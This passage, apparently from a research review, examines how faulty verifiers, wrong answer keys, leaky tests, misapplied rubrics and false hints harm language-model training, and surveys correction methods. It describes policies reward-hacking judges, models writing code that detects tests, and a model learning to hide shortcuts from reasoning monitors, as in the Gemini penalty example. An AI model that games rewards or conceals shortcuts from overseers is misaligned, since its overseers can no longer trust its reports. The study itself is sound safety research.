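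The starting model therefore matters as much as the verifier. A version of Qwen that its developers had already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python" during training, so the same faulty verifier did it no harm. The effect also depends on how consistently the verifier makes its mistake. The models did not exploit the mistake when the verifier accepted only half of the wrong answers containing "python". At 80%, training was much slower but did not end in complete collapse. Qwen's accuracy fell at first and began to recover after about 100 steps.

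These mistakes were artificial, but policies also learn to exploit similar ones in real model verifiers. Gupta and Joshi describe a language model judge that tended to accept answers with a stock opening. After training against this judge, the policy produced only the words "Thought Process:" in 94% of its outputs. With another judge, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

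### Answer keys drawn from the model's own mistakes

When the answer key for a question is wrong, the verifier rejects every right answer and accepts the wrong answer that matches the key. Each wrong key applies to only one question, so the model can't use it to learn a trick, such as adding a certain word, that earns reward on other questions. But the model can still learn the flawed method that leads to the key's answer, and that method may produce wrong answers to other questions.

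Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model trained entirely on incorrect answers came within 5% of one trained on correct answers. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) checked a sample of 20 of these supposedly wrong answers and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers but the original key listed only one, and in other cases the software had failed to recognise the same answer in a different form. Using GPT-5 Pro, other software and manual checks, Zhu and Kang removed 16.4% of the dataset and kept 12,769 problems whose keys really were wrong.

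Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on these keys was 8.5 to 10 points less accurate than the same model trained on correct keys, depending on the benchmark. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. The accuracy gap grew steadily with the share of wrong keys, from an average of 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

The wrong keys were Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own earlier mistakes, so the model could easily match them. Its average reward during training was 149% higher with the wrong keys than with correct ones, and a developer watching only the reward would have thought training was going unusually well. But the model's outputs became less varied, and given several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer problems than it had before training.

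Replacing the keys with random whole numbers between 1 and 1,000 hurt accuracy even more, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below where it was before training. Almost no answer would match such a key, so J is close to zero and the theory predicts drift. The few rewards would have gone to lucky guesses, which may explain why accuracy fell rather than drifted.

Human mistakes in a real dataset had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a collection of questions paired with database queries, and found that 372 of them (62%) needed correction. They trained five models, ranging from 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on the original examples and separately on the corrected ones. Models trained on the original examples were 5.7 to 12.1 percentage points less accurate than those trained on the corrected ones, as measured on a separately corrected test set. This is strong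 evidence that ordinary annotation errors harm this kind of training, at least when the dataset is small and most of it is faulty.

### Tests that let some wrong programs through

Tests for code often have the opposite fault of checking too little. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) compared two sets of tests for the same 250 programming tasks. The original set had about three tests per task and let some wrong programs pass. The other had about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Zhang trained a small coding model five times with each set, then tested all the resulting models on new tasks with the larger kind of test set.

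Models trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training. On new tasks they were 0.20 points behind, and a true gap above 0.75 points was unlikely, according to the analysis. Two other small models gave similar results. The original tests had exaggerated the models' progress without noticeably changing what they learned.

Some of the extra reward was deserved, because the larger test sets also had faults. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that had passed the original tests but failed the additional ones, and confirmed that about 48% were wrong. Many rewards still went to faulty code, so the lack of damage needs another explanation.

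Zhang argues that training mostly selected mistakes the models were already making. The untrained models produced the same wrong outputs, and the share of accepted programs that failed the additional tests did not grow during training. In one task with many such mistakes, all 55 confirmed wrong programs differed from each other. When a wrong program and a right one both pass, they get the same advantage, so training doesn't favor the wrong one. A gap in one task's tests also doesn't help the model with the next task, whereas the word "python" helped with every sum.

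These models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 400 steps. A more capable model might detect a flaw that the tests for many tasks share, such as not checking unusual inputs, and write code that ignores such inputs everywhere.

### Are noisy rewards harmless?

These results largely settle a dispute about whether bad rewards ruin reinforcement learning or do little harm. The two sides had usually tested different kinds of error. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on a random 40% of questions. The model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% without the reversals. Random reversals don't consistently reward any particular mistake, so they partly cancel out across questions, much as random labels do in supervised training. The wrong answer keys that Zhu and Kang used, by contrast, favoured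 mistakes the model already tended to make.

The disagreement is also smaller than the papers' titles suggest. With half of the keys wrong, Zhu and Kang's model lost about 3 points on the same benchmark, slightly less than the 3.9 points lost in the experiment with reversed rewards. The models and training methods differed, so this doesn't mean that wrong keys do less harm than reversed rewards. But one side was calling a loss of a few points tolerable, and the other was mainly describing what happens when every key is wrong.

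We can probably learn little about noise from a third set of results. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on that benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Random rewards have a J of zero, so the improvement had to come from something else. One explanation is that the model had seen the benchmark in pretraining. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Other proposed explanations are a side effect of the training algorithm and the strength of the model. Gupta and Joshi consider the cause unsettled, but the gains mostly disappeared with other model families and on newer problems.

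Even random noise can be harmful. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards on 30% of questions were reversed, although J was 0.4, which should only have slowed learning.

### When the judge misapplies the rubric

For open-ended tasks such as giving medical advice, a judge scores answers using a rubric instead of an answer key. The judge may misapply a sound criterion, or the rubric itself may have a wrong or missing criterion. A better judge fixes only the first problem.

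Some of the judge's mistakes are close to random. *RAR²* (2026), by Tencent's Hunyuan team and several universities, measured this by having the judge apply each criterion to the same answer several times. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, criteria with unstable verdicts made up more than 40% of the training signal. Making the judge always choose its most probable output gave steadier verdicts, but lowered agreement with experts by more than 15%. That change could make training worse, because a policy can more easily exploit a mistake that the judge makes every time.

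Systematic mistakes often involve crediting an answer for something it doesn't contain. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a patient who asks how often to have check-ups after a stent operation and whether this depends on the region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

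To see how common this is, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that a judge had credited with meeting a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything relevant to that criterion. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did in 69.8%. When only general remarks were deleted, the credit remained 93–95% of the time, so the relevant content did affect the judges' decisions, but only a little. When Fan and Yoon trained a model against each of these judges, the model's reward rose while its score from three stronger judges fell.

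They attribute some of this to the wording of the criteria. If an answer mentions regional differences, a judge can reasonably decide that it "considers the patient's location", but not that it "asks for the patient's location". A vague criterion can therefore make a judge look careless, and rewriting it may help more than paying for a stronger model.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tracked judges' mistakes through training. According to Gupta and Joshi, the study's weak judge wrongly credited 10.3% of unmet medical criteria and wrongly rejected 6.8% of met ones, measured against a panel of stronger models. The policy increasingly earned its reward from the judge's mistakes, even though these error rates give a seemingly safe J of 0.83. Among the criteria the judge newly credited during training, the share that did not deserve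 credit rose from 39% to 65%. There was no such rise with a strong judge.

A policy does not find every weakness in a judge. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted biases in judges to see which ones policies would exploit. Gupta and Joshi report that policies exploited six of the eight biases after 68 to 478 steps and never found the other two. Policies took longer to find biases less closely tied to the task, which is consistent with the arithmetic experiments, where starting frequency also mattered.

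These findings support the point in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) that a judge's mistakes only add noise when researchers are scoring a fixed set of answers. During training, however, a systematic mistake gives the model an incentive to produce whatever the judge wrongly rewards.

### When the rubric itself is wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues still had this problem when they used a strong judge. When other models compared answers without using the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% of prompts. Training had made the answers more complete, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Many of the criteria rewarded including specific information, and the rubric did too little to discourage false or irrelevant additions. The policy should keep adding statements if each one might satisfy another criterion and false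 ones are not penalized. The exact percentage is uncertain because the evaluators were also models and may share some of the judges' preferences.

Reversing criteria does more obvious damage. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which negated rubrics, which reward the opposite of what the developers want, cut scores from 23.4 to 2.9. Incomplete rubrics lowered scores much less. Gupta and Joshi compare the negated rubrics to a negative J and the incomplete ones to a J that is smaller but still positive.

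The harm from a missing criterion depends on whether the policy can gain on the remaining criteria by doing worse on the missing one. If a rubric for travel advice omits a criterion about visas, the policy gets no encouragement to mention them, and its answers are somewhat less useful. But training encourages false statements if the rubric has no criterion about them and they help to satisfy the other criteria.

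### A penalty in the wrong place

A developer can also apply a sound criterion to the wrong text. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning, where the model works through a task before it answers.

Penalising a model for shortcuts it mentions in its reasoning is risky. Suppose a developer wants to stop a coding model from taking a shortcut, such as writing code that recognises the tests and returns the expected results. In 100 attempts, the model takes the shortcut 40 times and mentions it in its reasoning in 30 of those, so a penalty based on the reasoning would miss the other 10. The model can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it. If it only stops mentioning the shortcut, it keeps whatever reward the shortcut earns.

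Suppose that after training the model takes the shortcut 38 times and mentions it 5 times. A developer who reads the reasoning sees mentions of the shortcut fall from 30 to 5, although the model takes it almost as often as before. Leaving out the shortcut is also far easier to learn than a trigger word, since the model in this example already left out about a quarter of its shortcuts.

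## What happens when a hint or critique given to the model is wrong?

Unlike a reward, which only scores an answer, a hint or critique makes a claim about the problem, and that claim can be false. How much harm a false hint does depends on whether it is still present when the model answers. If a user writes "I think it's 14", the model may agree, but its parameters don't change, so the next user is unaffected. If developers supply a false hint during training and later remove it, the damage can last, but only if the model learns something from the hint that it also applies to questions without hints.

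### A supervisor's answer in the prompt

In an appendix to their 2023 study, Burns and colleagues made their weak supervisors' mistakes as easy to copy as possible. They ended every prompt with "I think this is correct. What do you think?" or "I think this is incorrect. What do you think?", depending on the weak supervisor's label, and then trained the student model on that label.

Students hardly improved on their supervisors. The average PGR was 0.002, compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks. In the invented case, where the supervisor is right 80% of the time and the ceiling is 95%, a PGR of 0.002 would put the student at 80.03%. The confidence loss, which rewards a student for being confident in its own answers, raised PGR to about 0.8 on the original tasks but only to 0.046 ± 0.108 on these tasks, although it helped on several of them.

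With the added line, a student can match every training label by repeating one word in the prompt, whereas answering correctly would match only the labels the supervisor got right. Without the line, the student could copy a mistake only by working out from the question where the supervisor goes wrong, and a small model's mistakes are hard to predict. The confidence loss probably failed for a related reason. Once a student has learned to repeat the word, its own answer is the supervisor's label, so the loss's extra term pushes it towards the same mistake.

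This is an extreme case because the hint always matched the label, so training rewarded following it. The hint also appeared in the test questions. Without it, a student that had learned only to repeat a word from the hint couldn't have done so, but the experiment doesn't show how the students would have answered.

### A small critic for a larger model

A critique leaves the model more room to disagree than a hint does. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model with 3.8 billion parameters criticise the answers of one with 14 billion, which then revised them. The smaller model could help even if it could not answer the question itself, by pointing out that the reasoning was incomplete or that a condition was missing.

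The researchers repeated this up to 16 times per question and counted a question as solved if any of the final answers was right. To test the effect of a critique's quality, they also took one critique from these attempts and reused it in every attempt. The "best" critique was one that came before a change from a wrong answer to a right one, and the "worst" came before a change from right to wrong. The table shows the percentage of questions solved on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions.

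| Critique | GPQA, 4 attempts | GPQA, 16 attempts | IFEval, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.75 | 83.84 | 77.82 |
| New critique for each answer | 77.27 | 90.40 | 90.76 |
| Best critique, reused | 80.30 | 92.42 | 90.94 |
| Random critique, reused | 72.22 | 87.37 | 88.54 |
| Worst critique, reused | 68.18 | 83.33 | 87.99 |

On GPQA, the model scored slightly lower with the worst critiques than with none. The gap was one question at 16 attempts but 13 questions at four attempts, so bad critiques probably do some harm on GPQA. On IFEval, the model scored ten points higher with even the worst critiques than with none. The researchers did not test the larger model revising its answers without a critique, so some of that gain may come simply from having a second try.

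The ranking of the critiques is also less certain than it looks. With a single attempt there is only one critique to choose from, so the best, random and worst versions should score the same, but on IFEval they scored 73.8%, 71.3% and 68.3%. A "worst" critique need not have been false, since it might have been a fair comment that happened to come before a bad revision.

### How a model learns from a hint it won't have later

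Jin and colleagues then trained the larger model to do without the critic. They used a form of on-policy self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has extra information. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of the method, describe the standard procedure:

1. The model, as the student, sees only the problem and writes an answer.
2. A copy of the same model, as the teacher, sees the problem and some privileged information, such as a worked solution or a critique. It writes nothing. At each position in the student's answer, it gives a probability for every possible next token.
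3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at each position.
4. In use, the model sees only the problem.

In the usual version, training changes the student's score for each token in proportion to

p_T − p_S

where p_T is the teacher's probability for that token and p_S is the student's. Suppose the student has written "3 × 4 =" and gives 12 a probability of 0.60 and 14 a probability of 0.30. A teacher that has seen the right answer might give them 0.97 and 0.01, so the push is +0.37 for 12 and −0.29 for 14. If the hint wrongly contains 14 and the teacher follows it, giving 14 a probability of 0.90 and 12 only 0.08, the push is +0.60 for 14 and −0.52 for 12. But if the teacher disregards the hint and gives the same probabilities as the student, the push is zero. A wrong hint therefore does harm only at the positions where it changes the teacher's probabilities for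 the worse.

Jin and colleagues trained on a critique only if the revised answer was correct and a second check found the critique relevant and useful. With this method, the larger model's average accuracy on IFEval rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On 121 science questions held back from training, it rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end.

Running the filter requires knowing which revised answers are correct, so nobody could use it on problems the supervisors can't solve. This weakens the case for using weak critics on such problems. The filter also meant that the model hardly ever trained on a misleading critique. Jin and colleagues did not report a run without the filter, so their results can't show what the model would have learned from such critiques.

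### Hints that belong to another problem

A model that improves after training with hints may not have learned anything from them. In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving the teacher the answer to a different problem. Their model, Qwen3-1.7B, has a thinking mode, in which it writes out long reasoning before it answers. During training, the teacher had this mode on, while the student wrote short, direct answers. The researchers then tested the student with thinking mode on and no hints.

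Accuracy rose by 2.41 points when the teacher had seen the right answer, by 1.80 when it had seen no answer, and by 1.67 when it had seen another problem's answer. Each figure is uncertain by about 1.6 points, so the differences between them may be due to chance. Most of the improvement seems to have come from the teacher's thinking mode, and the answer added little whether it was right or wrong.

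Longer hints mattered more. When the researchers replaced a polished solution or a list of key steps with one of the same length from another problem, accuracy was about two points lower. They trained only one model for each comparison.

In *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Shrestha and Tessier (2026) trained the larger Qwen3-8B with thinking mode off for both teacher and student, so the two initially differed only in the hint. The model's average score on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 35.6% to 59.5% after training with correct solutions, but it rose further, to 67.6%, after training with solutions to other problems. Shrestha and Tessier suggest that training may recover reasoning habits the model already has in thinking mode, rather than teach it what is in the solution. Their measurements don't settle this, because they found much of the same similarity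 to thinking mode when they repeated the comparison with other problems.

Using an answer to a different problem as the hint is a mild test of wrong hints, because the teacher can disregard the content of a solution about triangles when the question is about prime numbers. These controls mainly show that improvement over the base model is poor evidence that wrong hints did no harm. A fair comparison also needs a student trained with correct hints and one trained with none.

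### Plausible wrong solutions

*On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information* (Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues, 2026) tested hints that were wrong but relevant. A 35-billion-parameter model wrote several solutions to each mathematics problem, and the researchers kept the problems for which it had produced both a right and a wrong one. They then trained 4-billion-parameter models either by self-distillation, in which only the teacher saw the solution, or by ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model learned to write the solution itself. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on new problems that the models attempted without seeing a solution.

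| Training method | Solutions used | Text problems | Problems with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-distillation | Correct | +1.95 | +3.69 |
| Self-distillation | Wrong | +1.95 | +2.98 |
| Fine-tuning | Correct | −5.65 | +2.06 |
| Fine-tuning | Wrong | +0.56 | +0.93 |

With self-distillation, wrong solutions worked about as well as correct ones. With fine-tuning on image problems, wrong solutions produced half the gain of correct ones. The contrast was clearest on image problems that the larger model could solve and the smaller one couldn't, where self-distillation added 11.8 points with correct solutions and 11.1 with wrong ones, while fine-tuning added 5.3 and 2.1. On text problems, however, fine-tuning on correct solutions made the model worse, so something other than correctness must have mattered there.

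To find out why, Radevski and colleagues compared the directions in which different solutions pushed the student, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. On the image problems, two correct solutions to the same problem scored 0.77, a correct and a wrong solution scored 0.72, and solutions to two different problems scored 0.34. Right and wrong solutions differed mainly near the end, where the final answer appears. In fine-tuning, the model learns to write that ending, but in self-distillation 69% of the student's attempts hit the length limit before reaching an answer.

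The wrong part of the hint had little chance to cause harm. The solutions were also probably nearly correct, because the larger model had solved each of these problems at least once. A solution that starts from a false premise, however, could affect the student's answer from the first line. The text result is weaker evidence than the image result, because even an unrelated solution had about half as strong an effect with text, and much of the gain may have had little to do with the solutions.

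### Wrong hints that agree with each other

Near misses on different problems are unlikely to share one mistake, so they don't teach a student a single false rule. Zuin, Huet and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Self-Distillation*, gave the teacher solutions that all followed the same unusual rule. In one task, the solutions treated every number as base nine. In another, they rotated the compass by 90 degrees, so that one cell "down" from (−2, 3) was (−3, 3) instead of (−2, 2). The student saw only the problems, with no mention of the rule, and the researchers tested the student without the solutions.

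The students learned these rules, which Zuin and colleagues treat as new conventions rather than mistakes. But for a developer who wanted ordinary arithmetic, every base-nine solution would be a wrong hint. This is the best evidence that a consistent error in privileged information can pass into a model that no longer receives that information.

Students learned the unusual rules much better when the teacher, who could see the solution, wrote the training answers than when the students wrote their own. A student that writes its own answer starts out with ordinary arithmetic, and the teacher can only adjust the probabilities along the way. This may partly protect the student from learning a wrong rule, but it also slows the learning of a right one. Ordinary fine-tuning on the solutions taught most tasks best, but the models lost more of their general abilities.

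### Correct hints that teach a false habit

A student can also pick up a mistake from correct hints. In *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher verified solutions, plans or lists of subproblems. With eight attempts per problem, the teacher solved 76.4% without help and between 95.9% and 99.4% with it. But students trained by these teachers scored 56%, 56% and 63% on a 30-problem competition, below a baseline of 66%. The gaps are only one to three problems, so the decline is uncertain.

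Some students referred to "the given solution" when they had been given only the question. The phrase makes sense for a teacher that has a solution in front of it, but is false when the student uses it. No supervisor had made this mistake. Training created it by passing the teacher's habits to a model that lacked the teacher's information.

Robert and Qader describe a less visible version of the problem. A teacher that has the answer rarely needs to write "wait" or "maybe" and try another approach, so it gives such words a lower probability. The student then learns to check its work less, although it still needs to. They cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which models that reason at length lost up to 17% of their accuracy after this kind of training.

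### What a false critique might teach

Researchers do not seem to have published an experiment that trains a model with deliberately false critiques written by people and then tests it without them. Studies of accurate critiques give some idea of where the damage would occur. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) found that critiques that followed the student's answer step by step raised accuracy by 5.27 points more than reference solutions did. A reference solution changed the teacher's probabilities throughout the answer, including the parts that were already right, while a critique changed them mainly where the reasoning failed. By the same logic, a false critique would mainly change the probabilities at the step it wrongly criticized.

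*A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) separates a critique into a quotation that locates the mistake and an explanation of the mistake. When the teacher is given the explanation, it assigns more probability to phrases that writers use to correct themselves. A critique that quotes the wrong step might therefore teach a student to express doubt about sound reasoning, and one with a false explanation might teach it to replace one mistake with another. Neither effect has been tested directly yet.

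False critiques could also affect training through the revisions they prompt. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) describes a method in which a model revises its answer after a critique, then learns to give the revised answer at the first attempt. If a false critique leads the model to replace a right answer with a wrong one, and the reward doesn't detect the error, the model learns the wrong answer.

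A teacher can be misled by the student's text even without a false critique. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports a test in which the teacher continued 85 wrong answers from various points, all on problems it could usually solve. As the teacher saw more of the student's text, the share of continuations that ended correctly fell from 82% to 29%, and the share that ended on the student's wrong answer rose from 1% to 35%. When the researchers instead asked the same teacher to point out errors in the text, the errors it flagged were about as likely to be real in long passages as in short ones.

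## Which methods keep supervisor mistakes out of the trained model?

Some safeguards act before a mistake reaches the student. Annotators can answer before they see an AI's suggestion, and developers can discard critiques that don't lead to a correct revision. Neither helps with mistakes already in the training data or in the verifier that scores the student's answers. To deal with those mistakes, researchers have tried repairing the data, selecting from it, modelling the supervisors, correcting the reward and telling the student how good its feedback is. Each method relies on knowing something about where supervisors go wrong, and fails when that knowledge is missing or mistaken.

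### Replacing bad demonstrations

*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) studies supervisors whose demonstrations and comparisons both contain mistakes. Models fine-tuned on the faulty demonstrations outperformed their supervisors but still learned some of the mistakes. DPO on the faulty comparisons, which was meant to improve the models further, hardly helped.

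The researchers attribute DPO's failure to improve the students to its penalty for moving away from the starting model. When the penalty was weak, the student learned the mistakes in the comparisons, and when it was strong, the student couldn't change enough to unlearn the mistakes in the demonstrations. DPO did improve the same students when the comparisons were always right.

Iterative label refinement uses the comparisons to edit the demonstrations instead. One round has five steps:

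1. Developers split the demonstrations into two halves and fine-tune a separate model on each.
2. Each model answers the prompts in the other half, because on its own half it would tend to repeat the mistakes it had just learned.
3. The supervisor compares each new answer with the existing demonstration.
4. Where the supervisor prefers the new answer, it replaces the demonstration. In the main experiments, at most 15% of the dataset could change per round, starting with the choices the supervisor was most confident about.
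5. Developers fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model on the edited dataset.

Suppose a supervisor compares each of a dataset's 1,000 demonstrations with a new answer to the same prompt. On 100 prompts the new answer is right and the demonstration is wrong, and on 60 the demonstration is right and the new answer is wrong. A supervisor who picks the right answer 70% of the time accepts 70 good replacements and 18 bad ones, so the dataset gains a net 52 right answers. When Ye and colleagues replaced demonstrations without these comparisons, the students got worse.

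When small models were the supervisors, refinement beat DPO in all four combinations of task and models, but only by a few points. On school mathematics, for example, a student with 7 billion parameters scored between about 35% and 38.5% with either method.

The researchers repeated the comparison with human workers, who had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 demonstrations and up to a minute to choose between each pair of answers. One worker described a "random forest", a machine learning method, as a forest missing from maps. Another worker then chose the model's correct explanation over that one. Refinement improved the student in both rounds. DPO improved it slowly when the penalty was strong, and quickly at first but not much further when the penalty was weak.

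These results looked most like the simulations in which comparisons were reliable, so the workers could probably still recognise a better answer when rushed. Time pressure mostly produces slips, which a second look can catch, so these results don't show what happens when supervisors believe the mistake. If the supervisor in the invented case accepts a false claim because the claim includes an exact percentage, the supervisor will probably reject the student's correction for the same reason.

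### Choosing which labels to trust

Developers can also leave out doubtful labels. *Trust Functions* describes a small network that estimates the probability that a weak teacher's answer is right, using the teacher's internal activations as it finishes the answer. Developers train this network on questions with known answers, then apply it to the teacher's answers to new questions and train the student only on those with the highest scores.

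The table shows accuracy in percent for five students. Each student trained on equal numbers of labels in the last three columns.

| Task and student | Teacher | Student before training | Weak labels chosen at random | Weak labels with high trust | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, OLMo2-13B | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| General knowledge, Qwen3-14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
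| Competition mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Chess puzzles, OLMo2-13B | 28.5 | 0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| Chess puzzles, Qwen3-14B | 6.9 | 0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

Selection made a large difference in the first row and a small one in the second and third, where randomly chosen weak labels had already produced most of the gain. In the last row, the student did better with trusted labels than with correct ones. About 5% of the trusted labels were wrong according to the dataset, but correcting them lowered accuracy slightly, to 43.6%. A chess program rated many of these "wrong" moves at least as highly as the official answer. The benefit therefore came mainly from which puzzles the trust function selected, rather than from more accurate labels.

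The trust function needs reliable answers to similar questions. It worked when developers trained it on one multiple-choice test and applied it to another, but it worked less well when the task changed form, such as from multiple choice to chess. If the "known" answers contain the teacher's misconception, the trust function will learn to trust it. Selection can also remove nearly everything on the subjects the teacher doesn't understand. In one test, developers used a small checked sample to keep the estimated error rate below 10%, and this left only 16.1% of the labels.

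*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes a way to keep the other questions. Developers train the student to predict whether it can answer a question correctly. If it probably can, they train it on its own answer. Otherwise, they train it on weak labels averaged over similar questions. Like the confidence loss, this method relies on the student's own predictions, so it could treat a misconception from pretraining as a correct answer.

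### Estimating which annotators are reliable

When several people label the same items, their disagreements give some information about who is careful. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* adds a competence c for each annotator to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−c(r_A − r_B))

An annotator with competence c = 0 chooses at random, and one with a high c nearly always picks the better answer. The method estimates every annotator's competence and all the scores together.

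Some annotators do worse than random guessing. *Trust, Don’t Trust, or Flip* (2026) considers people who consistently choose the wrong answer. If someone picks the wrong one of two options 90% of the time, developers can reverse those choices and learn as much as they would from someone who is right 90% of the time. Treating all annotators equally lets these people mislead the model, while removing them discards useful information.

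In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) estimate a fuller record for each annotator, showing how often they choose A, B or a tie when the right choice is A, when it is B and when it is a tie. Their program uses the current records to work out the probable right choice for each pair, uses those choices to update the records, and repeats.

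Suppose two annotators who are right 90% of the time choose A, and three who are right 60% of the time choose B. If A and B were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of A are

(0.9/0.1)² / (0.6/0.4)³ = 81 / 3.4 ≈ 24

So A has about a 96% probability of being right, although most annotators chose B. The method then trains with DPO and gives less weight to pairs on which reliable annotators disagree. It measures this disagreement by adding up the reliability scores on each side, which here come to 1.8 each. The pair therefore gets the lowest possible weight, about half that of a unanimous pair, even though the first calculation clearly favored A. Huang and colleagues report better results than with standard training.

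These calculations use no correct labels, so they work only if mistakes aren't widely shared. If three of five annotators believe the same falsehood, the program will probably treat it as the truth and mark the other two as unreliable, which reduces the weight of their votes on every other pair too. A single score for each annotator also hides gaps in knowledge, since someone who knows no medicine may be excellent on everything else. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a workshop abstract, proposes modelling what annotators know and how well they can judge, and reports reward models that gave more weight to factual accuracy.

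Huang and colleagues also assume that each pair has a true preference behind the conflicting votes, the kind of assumption that Ghafouri and colleagues question. Where annotators have different tastes, the method would treat the minority as unreliable.

### Modelling what the evaluator believes

A careful evaluator can still give the wrong rating after misunderstanding what the AI did. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest working out what the evaluator thought was happening. They describe behaviour as a set of features, each present to some degree, and assume that

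rating = sum of (how far the evaluator believes each feature is present × its value to the evaluator)

If developers know what an evaluator believes happened, they can infer the evaluator's values from the ratings, then apply those values to what really happened. When an evaluator praises a simulated robot hand that only seems to hold a ball, developers who know about the illusion can conclude that the evaluator values grasping. They would then reward real grasps instead of hands placed in front of balls.

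An evaluator's ratings don't always reveal their values, even when we know their beliefs exactly. If an evaluator believes every successful grasp is also gentle, a rating of 3 could mean they value the grasp at 3 and gentleness at 0, or the reverse. The evaluator's beliefs have to vary enough across examples to separate the features that can vary in reality.

Nobody has a full list of the features people think in, but Lang and Forré show that a substitute can be enough. The substitute must be able to represent every combination of values and ratings that the true model could, and still leave no ambiguity. They suggest building one from the internal features of a large AI model, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't test this.

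If developers have a mistaken model of the evaluator, training can teach the agent to hide its errors. In the earlier example of an agent that installs software, a visible failure is worth −5 to the rater, a hidden one −6, and not trying 0. Suppose the rater sees an empty log, thinks there is a 20% chance that it hides a failure, and rates it −1.2. Developers who know the rater's estimate can calculate that a hidden failure is worth −1.2/0.2 = −6. If they assume 25% instead, they get −4.8, and training then favors hidden failures over visible ones.

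Collecting more ratings would make the estimate of −1.2 more precise without correcting the 25%. In *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) warn of a similar problem when developers rank models by combining AI judges' verdicts. If the method wrongly treats all judges as equally reliable, extra data can make a wrong ranking look more certain.

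### Correcting for known error rates

If developers know how often a verifier errs, they can adjust its rewards. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, use

corrected reward = (reward − a) / (1 − a − b)

where a is the false-positive rate and b the false-negative rate. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.3, an accepted answer earns 1.6 and a rejected one −0.4. Right answers then average 0.7 × 1.6 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 1, and wrong ones 0.2 × 1.6 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0, just as with a perfect verifier.

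The correction doesn't identify which verdicts were wrong. Once training subtracts the group's mean reward, the formula multiplies every advantage by 1/J, which is 2 in this example. The usual division by the standard deviation would cancel this multiplication, so El Mansouri and colleagues either leave the division out or estimate what the standard deviation would be with a perfect verifier. The larger advantages still matter because random errors weaken the reward relative to the penalty for drifting.

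In tests with random errors at these rates, the correction raised a small Qwen model's accuracy on school mathematics from 65.9% to 70.6%, compared with 74.3% for error-free rewards. With lower error rates, it raised a small Llama model's accuracy from 59.8% to 71.0%, above the 65.7% it reached with error-free rewards. Removing noise can't fully explain the Llama result. The researchers suggest that the correction also helps the model generalise, but the larger training signal may have helped by itself.

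The correction also helped with real reward models, adding 2.3 to 6.7 points on mathematics and 0.1 to 1.5 on code. The researchers had to estimate these models' error rates, so they set aside 20% of the training questions, about 1,500 in the mathematics test, and spoiled half of the correct answers by changing numbers or adding bugs. A model's own wrong answers may be more convincing than these, so the measured false-positive rate may be too low.

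Gupta and Joshi describe another correction, by Xin-Qiang Cai and colleagues, that needs only the false-negative rate. Developers can estimate this rate during training by sending about 10% of rejected answers to a second verifier. When the verifier rejected right answers because of their format, the correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2.

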